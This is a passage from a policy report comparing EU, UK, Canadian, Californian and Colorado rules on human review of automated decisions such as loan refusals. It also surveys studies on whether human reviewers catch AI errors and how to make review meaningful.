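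This is the only general test here that requires a human to make the decision, and it does so only in the most serious cases. It fits the reasons for human judgment better than "solely automated" does, because a lasting harm usually gives a person a stronger claim to attention than a brief harm does.

Oddly, though, a department can avoid the requirement for a human decision by scoring well on its safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the available points for them, it can take 15% off its risk score. A system that scores 58% belongs at level III, where a human must make each final decision. The deduction lowers its score to about 49%, which is level II, where no human is needed for the final decision. Some credit for good data checks and a working appeal is reasonable, because they make a system safer. But better data checks don't provide anyone to hear an argument that the rule itself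 is unfair, and a department under pressure to cut costs will know exactly how many points it needs. The peer review that Canada requires might catch overly generous answers.

The directive applies to federal institutions but not to private banks, so it would help Leila only if she were borrowing from a federal department, for example through a student loan programme.

### "Significant decisions" in California and Colorado

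California's privacy regulations use both a list of decisions and a test of human involvement. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in a "significant decision", which is a decision to provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or healthcare. Businesses that already use such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

The rules define the human reviewer in more detail than EU law does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Software remains covered if the reviewer only clicks "confirm". When a reviewer meets all three requirements, the rules don't apply to the decision at all, however often the reviewer agrees with the software.

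For covered decisions, the business must tell people beforehand that it uses the technology, explain on request how the technology was used, and let them opt out. It can generally refuse the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

California's rules might still not help Leila with a bank loan, because the state's privacy statute exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law already governs. That includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. So although the regulations name lending as a significant decision, they don't cover much of the data that banks use to make it. Federal credit law entitles her to the main reasons for a refusal, but not to have a person reconsider it.

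Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, postponed it, and replaced it in May 2026 before it took effect. The replacement applies from 1 January 2027 to software that "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one on a loan. This covers a score that a human considers alongside other evidence, provided the score makes a real difference. After an adverse decision, the person can correct wrong data and ask for human review, so Leila could bring up the phone bill. The deployer has to provide the review only so far as is commercially reasonable. This limit may favour a lender with thousands of small loans, since a proper review of each refusal could easily cost more than the lender earns on a loan.

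### Britain drops the general prohibition

After leaving the EU, Britain kept Article 22 in its own version of the GDPR. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with four new ones, which have applied since February 2026. Article 22 prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means unless an exception applied, but the new articles generally allow them if the deployer provides safeguards. The deployer must give people information about the decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

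The old prohibition still applies, in a narrower form, to decisions that use sensitive data such as health, ethnicity or religious belief. If Leila's bank used only her income and debts, it could refuse her automatically without arguing that automation was necessary or that she had consented. Her right to human intervention after the refusal stays much the same, because a bank that relied on contract or consent already had to offer it. People lose more if their deployer would have struggled to fit any exception, because they might previously have stopped the automation altogether.

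The Act also puts into statute the test of "meaningful human involvement", which previously came mostly from guidance. Anyone applying the test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling. But ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement or as a similarly significant effect, so a future government could narrow the rule without a new Act of Parliament. British courts may take account of the SCHUFA ruling but are not bound by it, because it came after Britain left the EU.

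### The dispute over rewriting Article 22

The EU is considering a smaller change. On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. The proposal would replace the right in Article 22(1) with a rule that a significant decision "may" be solely automated, but only under the same three exceptions. It would also apply the contract exception "regardless of whether the decision could be taken otherwise than by solely automated means".

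Changing the right to a permission would have a limited effect because the list of lawful situations stays the same, though judges tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly. The change to the contract exception would matter more. On a strict reading, automation is rarely *necessary* for a loan, because a person could read Leila's application. The 2018 guidelines relax this slightly by accepting that a huge volume of applications may make it necessary. Under the Commission's wording, the bank would not need to argue this.

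In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance* (Vorniceanu, 2026), Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal of the campaign group European Digital Rights (EDRi) objects that a company could then justify automation simply on the grounds that its business model depends on it. This objection seems right, because a lender that promises an answer in ten seconds has itself chosen to make human review impossible. There is a reasonable case for a looser test for small, routine loans, where a strict necessity test mainly creates legal doubt and the borrower can still ask for human review afterwards.

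The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, resisted the rewrite early on. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed the first compromise text's apparent removal of the changes to Article 22's structure. In April the Cypriot government, which was chairing the talks, explained in *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (Council of the EU, 2026) that several governments had demanded that the text keep both the prohibition and the right. Its note of 11 June, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (Council of the EU, 2026), left that text unchanged. It also reported that many governments had complained about the lack of an impact assessment, and argued that simplification should not revise the GDPR's core principles.

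The Commission's idea about necessity survived in recital 38, part of the explanatory preamble in the Council of the EU's draft mandate of 22 June, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). Under the recital, a deployer may automate a decision even if a human could also make it. If several automated methods work equally well, the deployer should choose the least intrusive. The bank would then have to compare automated methods with each other, but not with a loan officer.

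Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), which favours bolder reform, objects that what remains of several GDPR changes has largely moved into recitals and guidance. Recitals do not bind as articles do, but they influence how courts interpret articles. A judge who followed recital 38 could reach much the same result the Commission wanted even though the existing right stays in the text, so EDRi's victory may be smaller than it looked in March.

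The original Article 22 remains the law until the European Parliament and the Council agree on a change. Ireland took over the Council's chair in July and proposed a new mandate on 2 October, according to European Law Blog's *A Tempting Shortcut*. The Council agreed its position on 21 October. Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reported on 24 November that negotiations could begin only once the Parliament had adopted its own position. The Society for Computers & Law's summary of the Council's position mentions no change to automated decisions, which suggests that governments regard Article 22 as largely settled, though that could still change in the talks. The Irish chair had already put a clause on AI and personal data back into the binding text after the Cypriot chair had moved it to a recital.

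### One refused loan under every test

In the table, the bank's software first refuses Leila with no human involved. The last column shows what changes if the bank adds a clerk who sees the word "refuse" and clicks to confirm.

| Test | What triggers it | What Leila gets with no human involved | With a clerk who only clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22, applied to the bank | A solely automated decision with a serious effect | A prohibition or, under the contract and consent exceptions, human review on request | Still applies, if anyone can show what the clerk does |
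| GDPR Article 22 after SCHUFA, applied to the agency | A score on which the bank draws strongly | The same protection against the agency | No change |
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | AI that assesses creditworthiness | A tested system that people can oversee | No change |
| Canada, if a federal department were the lender | Any system that makes or supports the decision | A human final decision at levels III and IV | Still covered, but the click may count as the human decision |
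| UK 2025 Act | A significant decision with no meaningful human involvement | Information, and human review on request | Still applies, with the same problem of proof |
| California | Software that replaces a human in a lending decision | Notice, and an opt-out or human appeal, though most bank data is exempt | Still applies, with the same exemption |
| Colorado, from January 2027 | Software that materially influences the decision | Correction of data and, where commercially reasonable, human review | No change |

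On paper, having a clerk click through the decision exempts the bank from very little, because most of these laws have been drafted or interpreted with that trick in mind. In practice, though, the bank classifies its own process. If it records that "a member of staff reviewed the application", Leila may never receive the notice that would have told her to ask for a review, and a regulator would have to inspect the clerk's work to find out whether the clerk had really reviewed it.

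A slightly more careful clerk could take the bank outside some of these laws. Suppose she spends three minutes on each file, glances at the payslips and has the power to approve the loan, but follows the software in 199 cases out of 200. Her review could plausibly count as meaningful involvement. If it does, Article 22 and the British and Californian rules no longer apply to the bank. The AI Act and Colorado's law still apply because they depend on the software's purpose or influence. The agency may also remain bound under SCHUFA, since the refusals still follow its scores so closely.

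Leila could end up worse off with this clerk than with no human at all. If software alone had refused her, she could have demanded that a person reconsider her case and told that person about the phone bill. Because the clerk's three-minute review legally counts as a human decision, the GDPR gives her no right to a second, more careful review by the bank. She could still ask the agency to correct its record, but the bank would not have to reopen her application.

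Colorado's law protects people whenever software has a real influence on a decision, whatever the clerk does, so a lender can't gain an exemption by adding three-minute reviews. The law therefore covers many more decisions, including some that a careful loan officer made with only modest help from a score. For refusals of credit, this wider coverage seems worthwhile, because a lender that already employs careful officers has little to fear from a second review.

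## What reviewers do when the system is wrong

Laws that give Leila a human reviewer are based on the assumption that the reviewer will catch the bank's mistakes. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on people working with AI, and on average the results give little reason to trust that assumption. But review has worked well in a few settings.

### People with AI, and AI alone

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined 1,955 effect sizes (measured differences in performance) from 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI did better than people working alone (g = 0.53). But in the experiments that also tested AI alone, which supplied 171 effect sizes, the combination did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever did better (g = −0.35).

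Hedges' g is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. It includes a small correction because small samples exaggerate differences. Suppose loan officers working alone average 70 out of 100 on a test, with a standard deviation of 10. If officers who use software score higher than that by a g of 0.53, they average about 75. If the software alone averages 79, the same officers score lower than the software by a g of about −0.35. They therefore make better decisions than officers working alone, but worse decisions than the software alone.

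The first comparison is useful to a bank deciding whether to buy the software, but the second is more relevant to a lawmaker who wants to add human oversight to software the bank already runs.

The researchers give several reasons for caution. The experiments differ so much that the average is weak evidence about any particular use, and some measured speed or creative quality instead of accuracy. The experiments that tested AI alone may also differ from the rest. AI agents found and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. When they removed 8 outliers from the 54 experiments, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

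The same team had found much the same thing two years earlier in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments. The average effect was 0.64 for the first comparison and −0.23 for the second. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) warn in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that those experiments mostly used older and often simple AI. The team's newer analysis excludes simple classifiers and still finds a shortfall, so weak software probably doesn't explain the shortfall.

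The 2024 analysis also found that the result depends heavily on who is better at the task. The combination beat both people and the AI when people outperformed the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone, so they must have changed more than 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. On the birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help, so they must have corrected at least 63% of its mistakes. The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to distrust the AI.

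This is a problem for laws that require human review, because deployers usually buy software for tasks they expect it to do well.

### Biased advice about jobs and loans

Lawmakers often hope that a reviewer will stop software from discriminating. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). The researchers first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and decide how much of a loan to repay, then trained software to predict who would do well. Each professional chose one person to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of these people, and earned more if the chosen person performed well.

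One group of professionals decided alone. Another saw advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The last group saw advice from a "generic" model that used both, strongly favouring men and mildly favouring Germans. The researchers told this group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory model as often as the fair one. Even when a model clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to discount advice because it comes from a machine. Most of the professionals would have earned more by following either model every time.

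The biased advice still affected their decisions. Professionals deciding alone slightly favoured women. That preference disappeared with the fair model and turned into a preference for men with the generic model. A reviewer can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still pass on its bias. A regulator can't conclude that a bank's staff are catching the software's mistakes just because they often overrule it.

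EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. Its experiment supports that conclusion, although participants chose between strangers for a few euros, which is very different from hiring a colleague.

### Where review helped

A default judgment is a ruling for the party that brought a case, made because the other side never responded. Staff at the main trial court in Los Angeles spend about four minutes checking each debt collector's request for one. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi et al., 2026) found that six of the 92 requests it examined had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment. The court had granted all 92, so human review was missing serious defects without any AI involved.

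The researchers then gave 66 law students such cases to review, and randomly assigned some to work with an AI assistant. For each legal requirement, the assistant recommended an answer and highlighted the passages in the file that supported it. Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. They caught most of its mistakes, but accepted a few where unaided students answered correctly. They also scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the difference was not statistically significant.

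Assistance improved some results more than others, though the numbers are small. Among the most serious defects, assisted students caught 9 of 11 and unaided students caught 8. When a debt collector had asked for too much money, assisted students caught 17 of 18 cases and unaided students caught 11. Wrongful rejections of valid cases fell from 18% to 9% with assistance.

The students could check a recommendation by reading one highlighted sentence, which is much easier than deciding whether a stranger will repay a loan. They also had 80 minutes of training, a checklist and up to ten minutes per case. The trial shows that review can work under good conditions, but the court's record suggests those conditions are not typical.

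Recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, also came closer to selecting women and men at equal rates than their software did. Kaya and Bogers (2026) studied 58,765 vacancies over 27 months in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*. They divided the rate at which women in the CV database were selected by the rate for men, so that 1 means parity. If Jobindex had contacted the software's top candidates, the ratio would have been 0.699. It was 0.813 for recruiters who ignored the software's suggestions and 0.854 for those who looked at them before doing their own search.

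Recruiters achieved the last figure partly by correcting the software's list and partly by searching beyond it. The candidates they picked from the list had a ratio of 0.791, which was better than the software's own choices but worse than when recruiters searched without it. The candidates they found afterwards in their own searches had a ratio of 0.876, which raised the total. A clerk who can only accept or reject a recommendation has no way to search for alternatives.

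The recruiters decided when to consult the suggestions, often according to how difficult the vacancy seemed, so the vacancies in the two groups may have differed. The ratio compares women and men across the whole database, including people unsuited to the job, and doesn't measure whether the recruiters chose well. Still, the recruiters were doing real work on a large scale, and they couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender.

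### Wrong advice on mammograms

In the best-known experiment on wrong advice, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. The radiologists saw a suggested grade for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

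| Radiologists' experience | Graded correctly when the suggestion was right | Graded correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the images right when the suggestion was wrong. The comparison used different images, so harder cases could explain some of the gap.

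In a later study, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from Britain's breast screening programme examined 60 cases unaided, and then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. Among cancers the tool missed, the median share that readers caught fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the tool. An eye tracker showed that they also looked at slightly fewer points per second in the images of those cancers when using the tool.

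False alarms had the opposite effect. When the tool marked something suspicious in a healthy breast, the share of such cases that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. The tool showed a score beside each mark, and a low score may have reassured readers about something that had worried them before. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the researchers advise manufacturers to concentrate on reducing missed cancers, since readers may dismiss false alarms themselves.

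The researchers deliberately included cases that the tool got wrong, which made up nearly half of the set. The experiment therefore measures what happens when the tool fails, and provides little evidence about whether screening improves overall. AI support can improve results when the mix of right and wrong advice is more ordinary. The RSNA, a radiology society, reports that 12 radiologists who read 150 women's examinations detected cancer more accurately with AI support, and a large Swedish screening trial also found more cancers with it.

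### Why mistakes get past reviewers

Automation bias accounts for much of what happened with the mammograms. The readers seem to have searched less thoroughly where the tool showed nothing. People can also search hard and still agree with the machine. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told participants that a language model was right most of the time, then let them check its answers online. After their research, participants became more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones. In a separate experiment, participants who read arguments for both possible answers did better when the model was wrong, but the method brought no overall gain. The EU's AI Act mentions automation bias by name, as Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, but awareness of the bias is not enough to prevent it.

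Attention also fades when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, a professor at Harvard Medical School, says in Diagnostic Imaging (2025) that radiologists miss more disease as it becomes rarer among the scans they read. Reviewers of a very accurate system are in much the same position. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), one AI user told interviewers that they checked a system at first but became "mindless" once it was doing well. The researchers also watched 36 people do programming tasks with an AI agent. Participants readily noticed when its code visibly failed, but they often missed hidden faults while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't have revealed them.

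Even a fully alert reviewer may struggle to catch a better system's mistakes, because those that remain tend to be more convincing. Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026), in *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, showed 801 people pairs of faces, including pairs of different people that commercial software had wrongly matched. Reviewers caught some of these errors, but fewer of those that would get through at the strictest settings, because the faces were more alike. Each person saw only 12 pairs, with the same number of errors from each setting, and wasn't shown the software's decisions, so boredom and automation bias can't explain the difference. Reviewers also did better with some algorithms than with others of similar accuracy, so a buyer who compares only accuracy could choose software whose mistakes are unusually hard for people to see.

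Reviewers may also lose skill through lack of practice. Margondai and colleagues discuss a study of experienced doctors who began using AI during colonoscopies. In procedures done without the AI, the doctors found growths called adenomas 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% afterward. The problem is plausible, but this evidence is weak because the study covered only 19 doctors and the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection.

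Heavy workloads make these problems worse. Los Angeles court staff have four minutes to check more than a dozen requirements, and few people could do that reliably. In busy periods, managers at Jobindex tell recruiters to spend less time on each vacancy. Kaya and Bogers think this may explain why the gender ratio varied from month to month. The candidates whom recruiters considered more closely were also a more balanced group.

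A reviewer may spot a mistake and still leave it alone, because they can partly blame the software if they follow a wrong recommendation but not if they wrongly override it. Nevada's plan to investigate each disagreement between a referee and the software's draft would add to the pressure not to override. Experiments are poorly suited to studying this pressure, because volunteers have no job to lose. The nearest evidence comes from follow-up interviews and workshops that Gaudeul and colleagues held with 13 professionals. The professionals saw themselves as representing their employer, put its interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted, and wanted clearer guidance on when to override.

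Reviewers may override the system selectively. In the same experiment, professionals' own preferences about gender and nationality influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, partly because people overrode it in favour of the applicants they already preferred. Judges who use risk scores can do the same. Reviewers could therefore reintroduce a bias that the deployer had removed from its software.

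### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose a bank's software makes 10,000 loan decisions and gets 4% of them wrong. A clerk reviews every decision. Her detection rate is 50%, so she corrects 200 of the 400 wrong decisions. Her false override rate is 5%, so she wrongly changes 480 of the 9,600 right ones. This leaves 200 old errors and 480 new ones, and the error rate rises from 4% to 6.8%.

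This review, like any other, reduces errors only if *de* is greater than *o*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the software's error rate, or equivalently if *d*/*o* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. The table shows how the same clerk's effect on errors changes as the software improves.

| Software's error rate | Errors before review | Errors after review | *d* must exceed *o* by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
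| 20% | 2,000 | 1,400 | 4 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 950 | 9 |
| 4% | 400 | 680 | 24 |
| 1% | 100 | 545 | 99 |

The clerk stops being useful once the software's error rate falls below about 9%. At an error rate of 1%, even a clerk who caught every mistake would add more errors than she removed if she also changed 5% of the right decisions.

The mammogram figures from Dratsch and colleagues allow a rough check with real reviewers. Very experienced radiologists corrected 45.5% of the wrong suggestions and departed from 17.7% of the right ones. At those rates, their review would reduce errors only if the AI were wrong in more than 28% of cases. For the inexperienced radiologists, the threshold would be about half of cases.

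Telling reviewers to be tougher doesn't solve this. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out a faint signal from noise. How well someone can tell right decisions from wrong ones is separate from how much doubt they need before they object. A more suspicious clerk will catch more mistakes but also change more right decisions. In the standard model of such tasks, if Leila's clerk became cautious enough to change only 1% of right decisions, she would catch about 25% of the wrong ones, and the bank's error rate would stay at almost exactly 4%. To lower it much, she would need to get better at telling right decisions from wrong ones, for instance by seeing evidence that the software lacks.

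The table holds the clerk's performance constant as the software improves, but her detection rate will probably fall as mistakes become rarer and more convincing. Reviewers who come to trust a good system may also override it less, which limits the damage. But if a reviewer never overrides the system, the bank is paying for reviews that have no effect on errors.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, although a missed cancer is far worse than an unnecessary second scan. Its result also depends on which cases the reviewer sees, because *e* is the error rate among only those cases. Of the 590 drivers whom Ana's platform flagged for fraud, 495 were honest. A reviewer no better than Leila's clerk would clear about 248 of the honest drivers and about five who had cheated.

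## What makes a human review more than a formality

Employers control many of the causes of these failures, such as how long a reviewer has for each file and what happens when she disagrees with the software. The EU's AI Act deals with some of them in two articles. Article 14, in the current text given by the European Commission (*Article 14*), requires providers to build a high-risk system so that its overseers can understand its limits, interpret and reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. Neither article sets a minimum time per case or protects a reviewer who disagrees. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, criticise the Act for lacking rules on how organisations should run oversight and how long it should last.

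The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*, from May 2026, is more practical. The EDPS wrote it for EU institutions to assess themselves, and warns that it doesn't test legal compliance. Still, an outsider could ask a bank most of the checklist's questions.

### Power to change the result

In 2020 the exam regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise pupils' grades, and about 40% of pupils got lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the EDPS reports that the group had no power to change how Ofqual used the algorithm.

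Giving reviewers the formal power to override an automated decision may not be enough. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort jobseekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could officially override the software, but some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

A better check is to ask for real cases in which a reviewer reversed the software and see whether the reversals took effect. An inspector could also sit beside Leila's clerk at the bank and count the steps each decision takes. If confirming a refusal takes one click and approving the loan takes a form and a manager's signature, the clerk has less power than the bank claims.

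### Something to judge besides the score

A clerk who sees only that Leila scored 41 out of 100 can't discover that the unpaid phone bill is a mistake. *Human supervision and decision-support systems* (Barot, 2024), a study for the French regulator CNIL, points out that checking a bare number usually means redoing the calculation behind it. It cites a 1999 experiment with marketing forecasts, in which people tended to ignore reliable ones or make them worse by adjusting them. Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* summarises guidance under which reviewers must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm didn't use.

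Many providers offer an explanation beside the score, but in an experiment with 220 clinicians choosing antidepressants, wrong recommendations did more damage when they came with short, easy explanations. An explanation mostly repeats the software's own reasoning, whereas separate evidence, such as a bank statement, could contradict it. To check this condition, an outsider can take a decision that turned out wrong and ask whether anything on the reviewer's screen could have revealed the mistake.

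The reviewer also has to be competent enough to use what she sees. Barot finds that experts generally rely on software less than novices do, though this can turn into overconfidence. In the antidepressant experiment, clinicians who knew such systems well were less likely to follow a recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. Training on selected examples seems more promising. In one experiment Barot describes, researchers showed people cases where a question-answering model was right, wrong, and confidently wrong. Afterwards, the participants were better at deciding when to leave the answer to the model.

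EU legislators recently softened the general duty to train staff. Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that organisations used to have to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy, and now must take measures to support it. People who oversee high-risk systems must still be competent, but a training certificate is weak evidence of competence. An inspector would learn more by testing reviewers on old files with known answers, some with the software's advice and some without.

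### Time, and freedom to disagree

In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave experts in computer science and psychology 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Many of the experts tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline grades or on the kinds of answer the AI handled badly.

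Time is the easiest condition to check from outside, because most systems record when a reviewer opens and closes a file. The average review time can mislead, since a clerk who spends ten minutes on a few files and five seconds on the rest may still average three minutes. An auditor should count the refusals that took only seconds. A long review proves less, because the clerk may have left the file open while away. The EDPS checklist also covers whether reviewers have a maximum workload per shift and whether they must do other work at the same time.

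Performance targets can discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an automated decision, even if no manager threatens them. Under Robodebt, an Australian schem that sent automated debt notices to welfare recipients from 2016 to 2019, staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), many let them through without a proper check, partly because their targets rewarded the number of notices. Reviewers also have a reason to agree with the software because they know they can then partly blame it for mistakes. But holding them responsible for everything would create what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where people take the blame for failures of a system they had little control over.

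The EDPS recommends that operators have the authority to halt an entire system without fear of reprisal, and that organisations look for the root cause of a failure before blaming a person. To check for reprisals, an outsider could compare the appraisals and bonuses of reviewers who often override the software with those of reviewers who rarely do. Confidential interviews with reviewers would also help, especially with those who have left.

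### What the AI Act requires about automation bias

Article 14 requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias, and they examine what it requires anyone to do about that bias.

Taken literally, the clause requires the provider to enable awareness of the bias but doesn't require anyone to reduce it. A provider might conclude that a warning in the manual is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this reading because Article 14 also requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to find out whether its measures work.

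The deployer controls workload and training, which also affect automation bias, but Article 26 doesn't mention the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the "competence, training and support" the article requires should include awareness of automation bias. That reading is plausible, though a deployer could dispute it. They also see a risk that a provider worried about compliance could design software that encourages reviewers to doubt it too much. The extra mistakes would harm the deployer and the people it decides about.

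A breach would be difficult to prove. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer deferred to the software, because careful reviewers also make mistakes. Even with many decisions to examine, people may disagree about which were right. A provider might call hiring software fair if it selects women at no less than 80% of the rate for men, while a court applying discrimination law might disagree. Laux and Ruschemeier expect that, for now, courts would have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what reviewers had learned about the tendency to defer to software and how quickly they decided.

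A deployer that satisfies both articles may still be making solely automated decisions under the GDPR, since the test in the SCHUFA ruling is how much the outcome depends on the score. Laux and Ruschemeier want the AI Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people work with AI. A draft standard on logging, transparency and human oversight was still in development in December 2025, when Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), revised its guide to Article 14.

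### Telling an accurate system from an idle reviewer

The override rate is the share of the software's decisions that reviewers change. As at Ana's platform, a low rate may mean that the software is accurate or that reviewers aren't checking its decisions. Spanish police use a system called VioGén to assess the risk of domestic violence. An external audit found that officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS says this may reflect trust in the tool but also raises doubts about whether officers were using their own judgment.

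Security staff who screen X-ray images face a similar problem, since real threats are so rare that it is hard to judge a screener by their record. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts realistic fake threats at unpredictable intervals and gives screeners immediate feedback on whether they caught them. A bank could likewise give its reviewers invented loan applications with wrong automated recommendations.

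Suppose two banks each give a clerk 1,000 real decisions to review, with 50 planted errors mixed in. Each clerk overrides 20 of the real decisions, and a later check finds that 16 of those 20 overrides were right.

| | Clerk A | Clerk B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate on real decisions | 2% | 2% |
| Overrides that were right | 16 | 16 |
| Planted errors caught | 40 of 50 | 5 of 50 |
| Estimated detection rate | 80% | 10% |
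| Estimated errors by the software | 20 | 160 |
| Estimated errors the clerk missed | 4 | 144 |

If clerk A catches 80% of errors and corrected 16, the software probably made about 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20. The same calculation for clerk B gives 160. That estimate is rough because it relies on only 50 planted errors, and the true figure could be anywhere from about 75 to 370. But even 75 is far above the estimate for clerk A. The two banks would report identical override rates, although clerk A's bank has accurate software and an alert clerk, while clerk B's has inaccurate software and an inattentive clerk.

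The bank will overestimate its clerk if the planted errors are easier to spot than the real ones, and the face-matching experiment showed how convincing an accurate system's remaining mistakes can be. The bank should also plant applications with correct recommendations, because a clerk who rejected every recommendation would catch all 50 errors. The EDPS checklist recommends planted anomalies where they don't harm operators' performance or affect real people. The EDPS also says that fake threats keep screeners attentive, but it gives no figures, so there is a stronger case for planting errors to measure review than to improve it.

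Auditors can also re-examine a sample of past decisions, and the checklist gives 10% as an example. This finds real mistakes, but few of them if the software is good. At clerk A's bank, a 10% sample would contain about two of the software's errors, too few to estimate how many she catches.

### First opinions and second opinions

A reviewer who sees the recommendation first may never form an opinion of her own. Barot describes an experiment in which doctors received diagnostic advice labelled as coming from either an AI or a person, though people had written all of it. The quality of the advice affected their diagnoses whichever label it carried. Barot suggests that the doctors may have followed it because they hadn't yet made up their minds, rather than out of deference to a machine.

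If so, having the clerk record her own decision before the score appears should help. Other research offers some indirect support, having found that advice had less influence when it contradicted an opinion the person already held. But the clerk may also stick to her decision when the software is right, so Barot expects the method to work best when the first opinion isn't firmly fixed. The method also takes longer, but it leaves a record that lets an auditor count how often the clerk changed her mind after seeing the score, and how often she was wrong to do so.

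The software made 400 errors in 10,000 decisions. Leila's clerk corrected half of them but wrongly changed 5% of the correct decisions. If the bank hired more clerks who were exactly as good, worked separately and made independent mistakes, adding a second reviewer could reduce or increase errors, depending on who had the final say.

| Who can overturn the software | Errors corrected | Correct decisions spoiled | Errors left |
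|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| One clerk | 200 | 480 | 680 |
| Either of two clerks | 300 | 936 | 1,036 |
| Two clerks, only if they agree | 100 | 24 | 324 |
| Two clerks, with a third to settle disagreements | 200 | 70 | 270 |

The last arrangement is the best here, and takes a little over twice as much work as having one clerk. In practice the gain would be smaller, because colleagues tend to miss the same difficult mistakes, especially if they have all seen the same score. This is a good reason to hide each clerk's answer from the others. Barot favours a related arrangement in which a person and the software decide separately and a third party settles any disagreement, ideally without knowing which answer came from the software.

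The AI Act requires two reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd. A deployer can't act on a match unless two competent people have separately confirmed it, so either one can block action. That makes sense if acting on a false match is much worse than missing a true one. But EU or national law can waive the requirement as disproportionate for policing, migration, border control and asylum, which are among the settings where a false match can do the most harm.

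### Written reasons and divided work

Requiring written reasons slows reviewers down and gives an auditor something to read. But if reviewers have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the software becomes the easy option. A better rule would require a reason for every refusal, based on something in the file other than the score. There is little evidence that requiring reasons makes decisions more accurate. Barot reports that an AI model often chose the right diagnosis while misdescribing the medical image it had supposedly relied on, and people can also justify a conclusion they reached some other way. An auditor can at least look for reasons that recur word for word or would fit any applicant.

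The bank could also stop asking the clerk to repeat the software's work. The software could add up Leila's debts and list any doubtful entries, and the clerk could ring her about the phone bill to get evidence the software lacks. The Los Angeles court trial is encouraging because the assistant found the relevant passages and the students judged what they meant.

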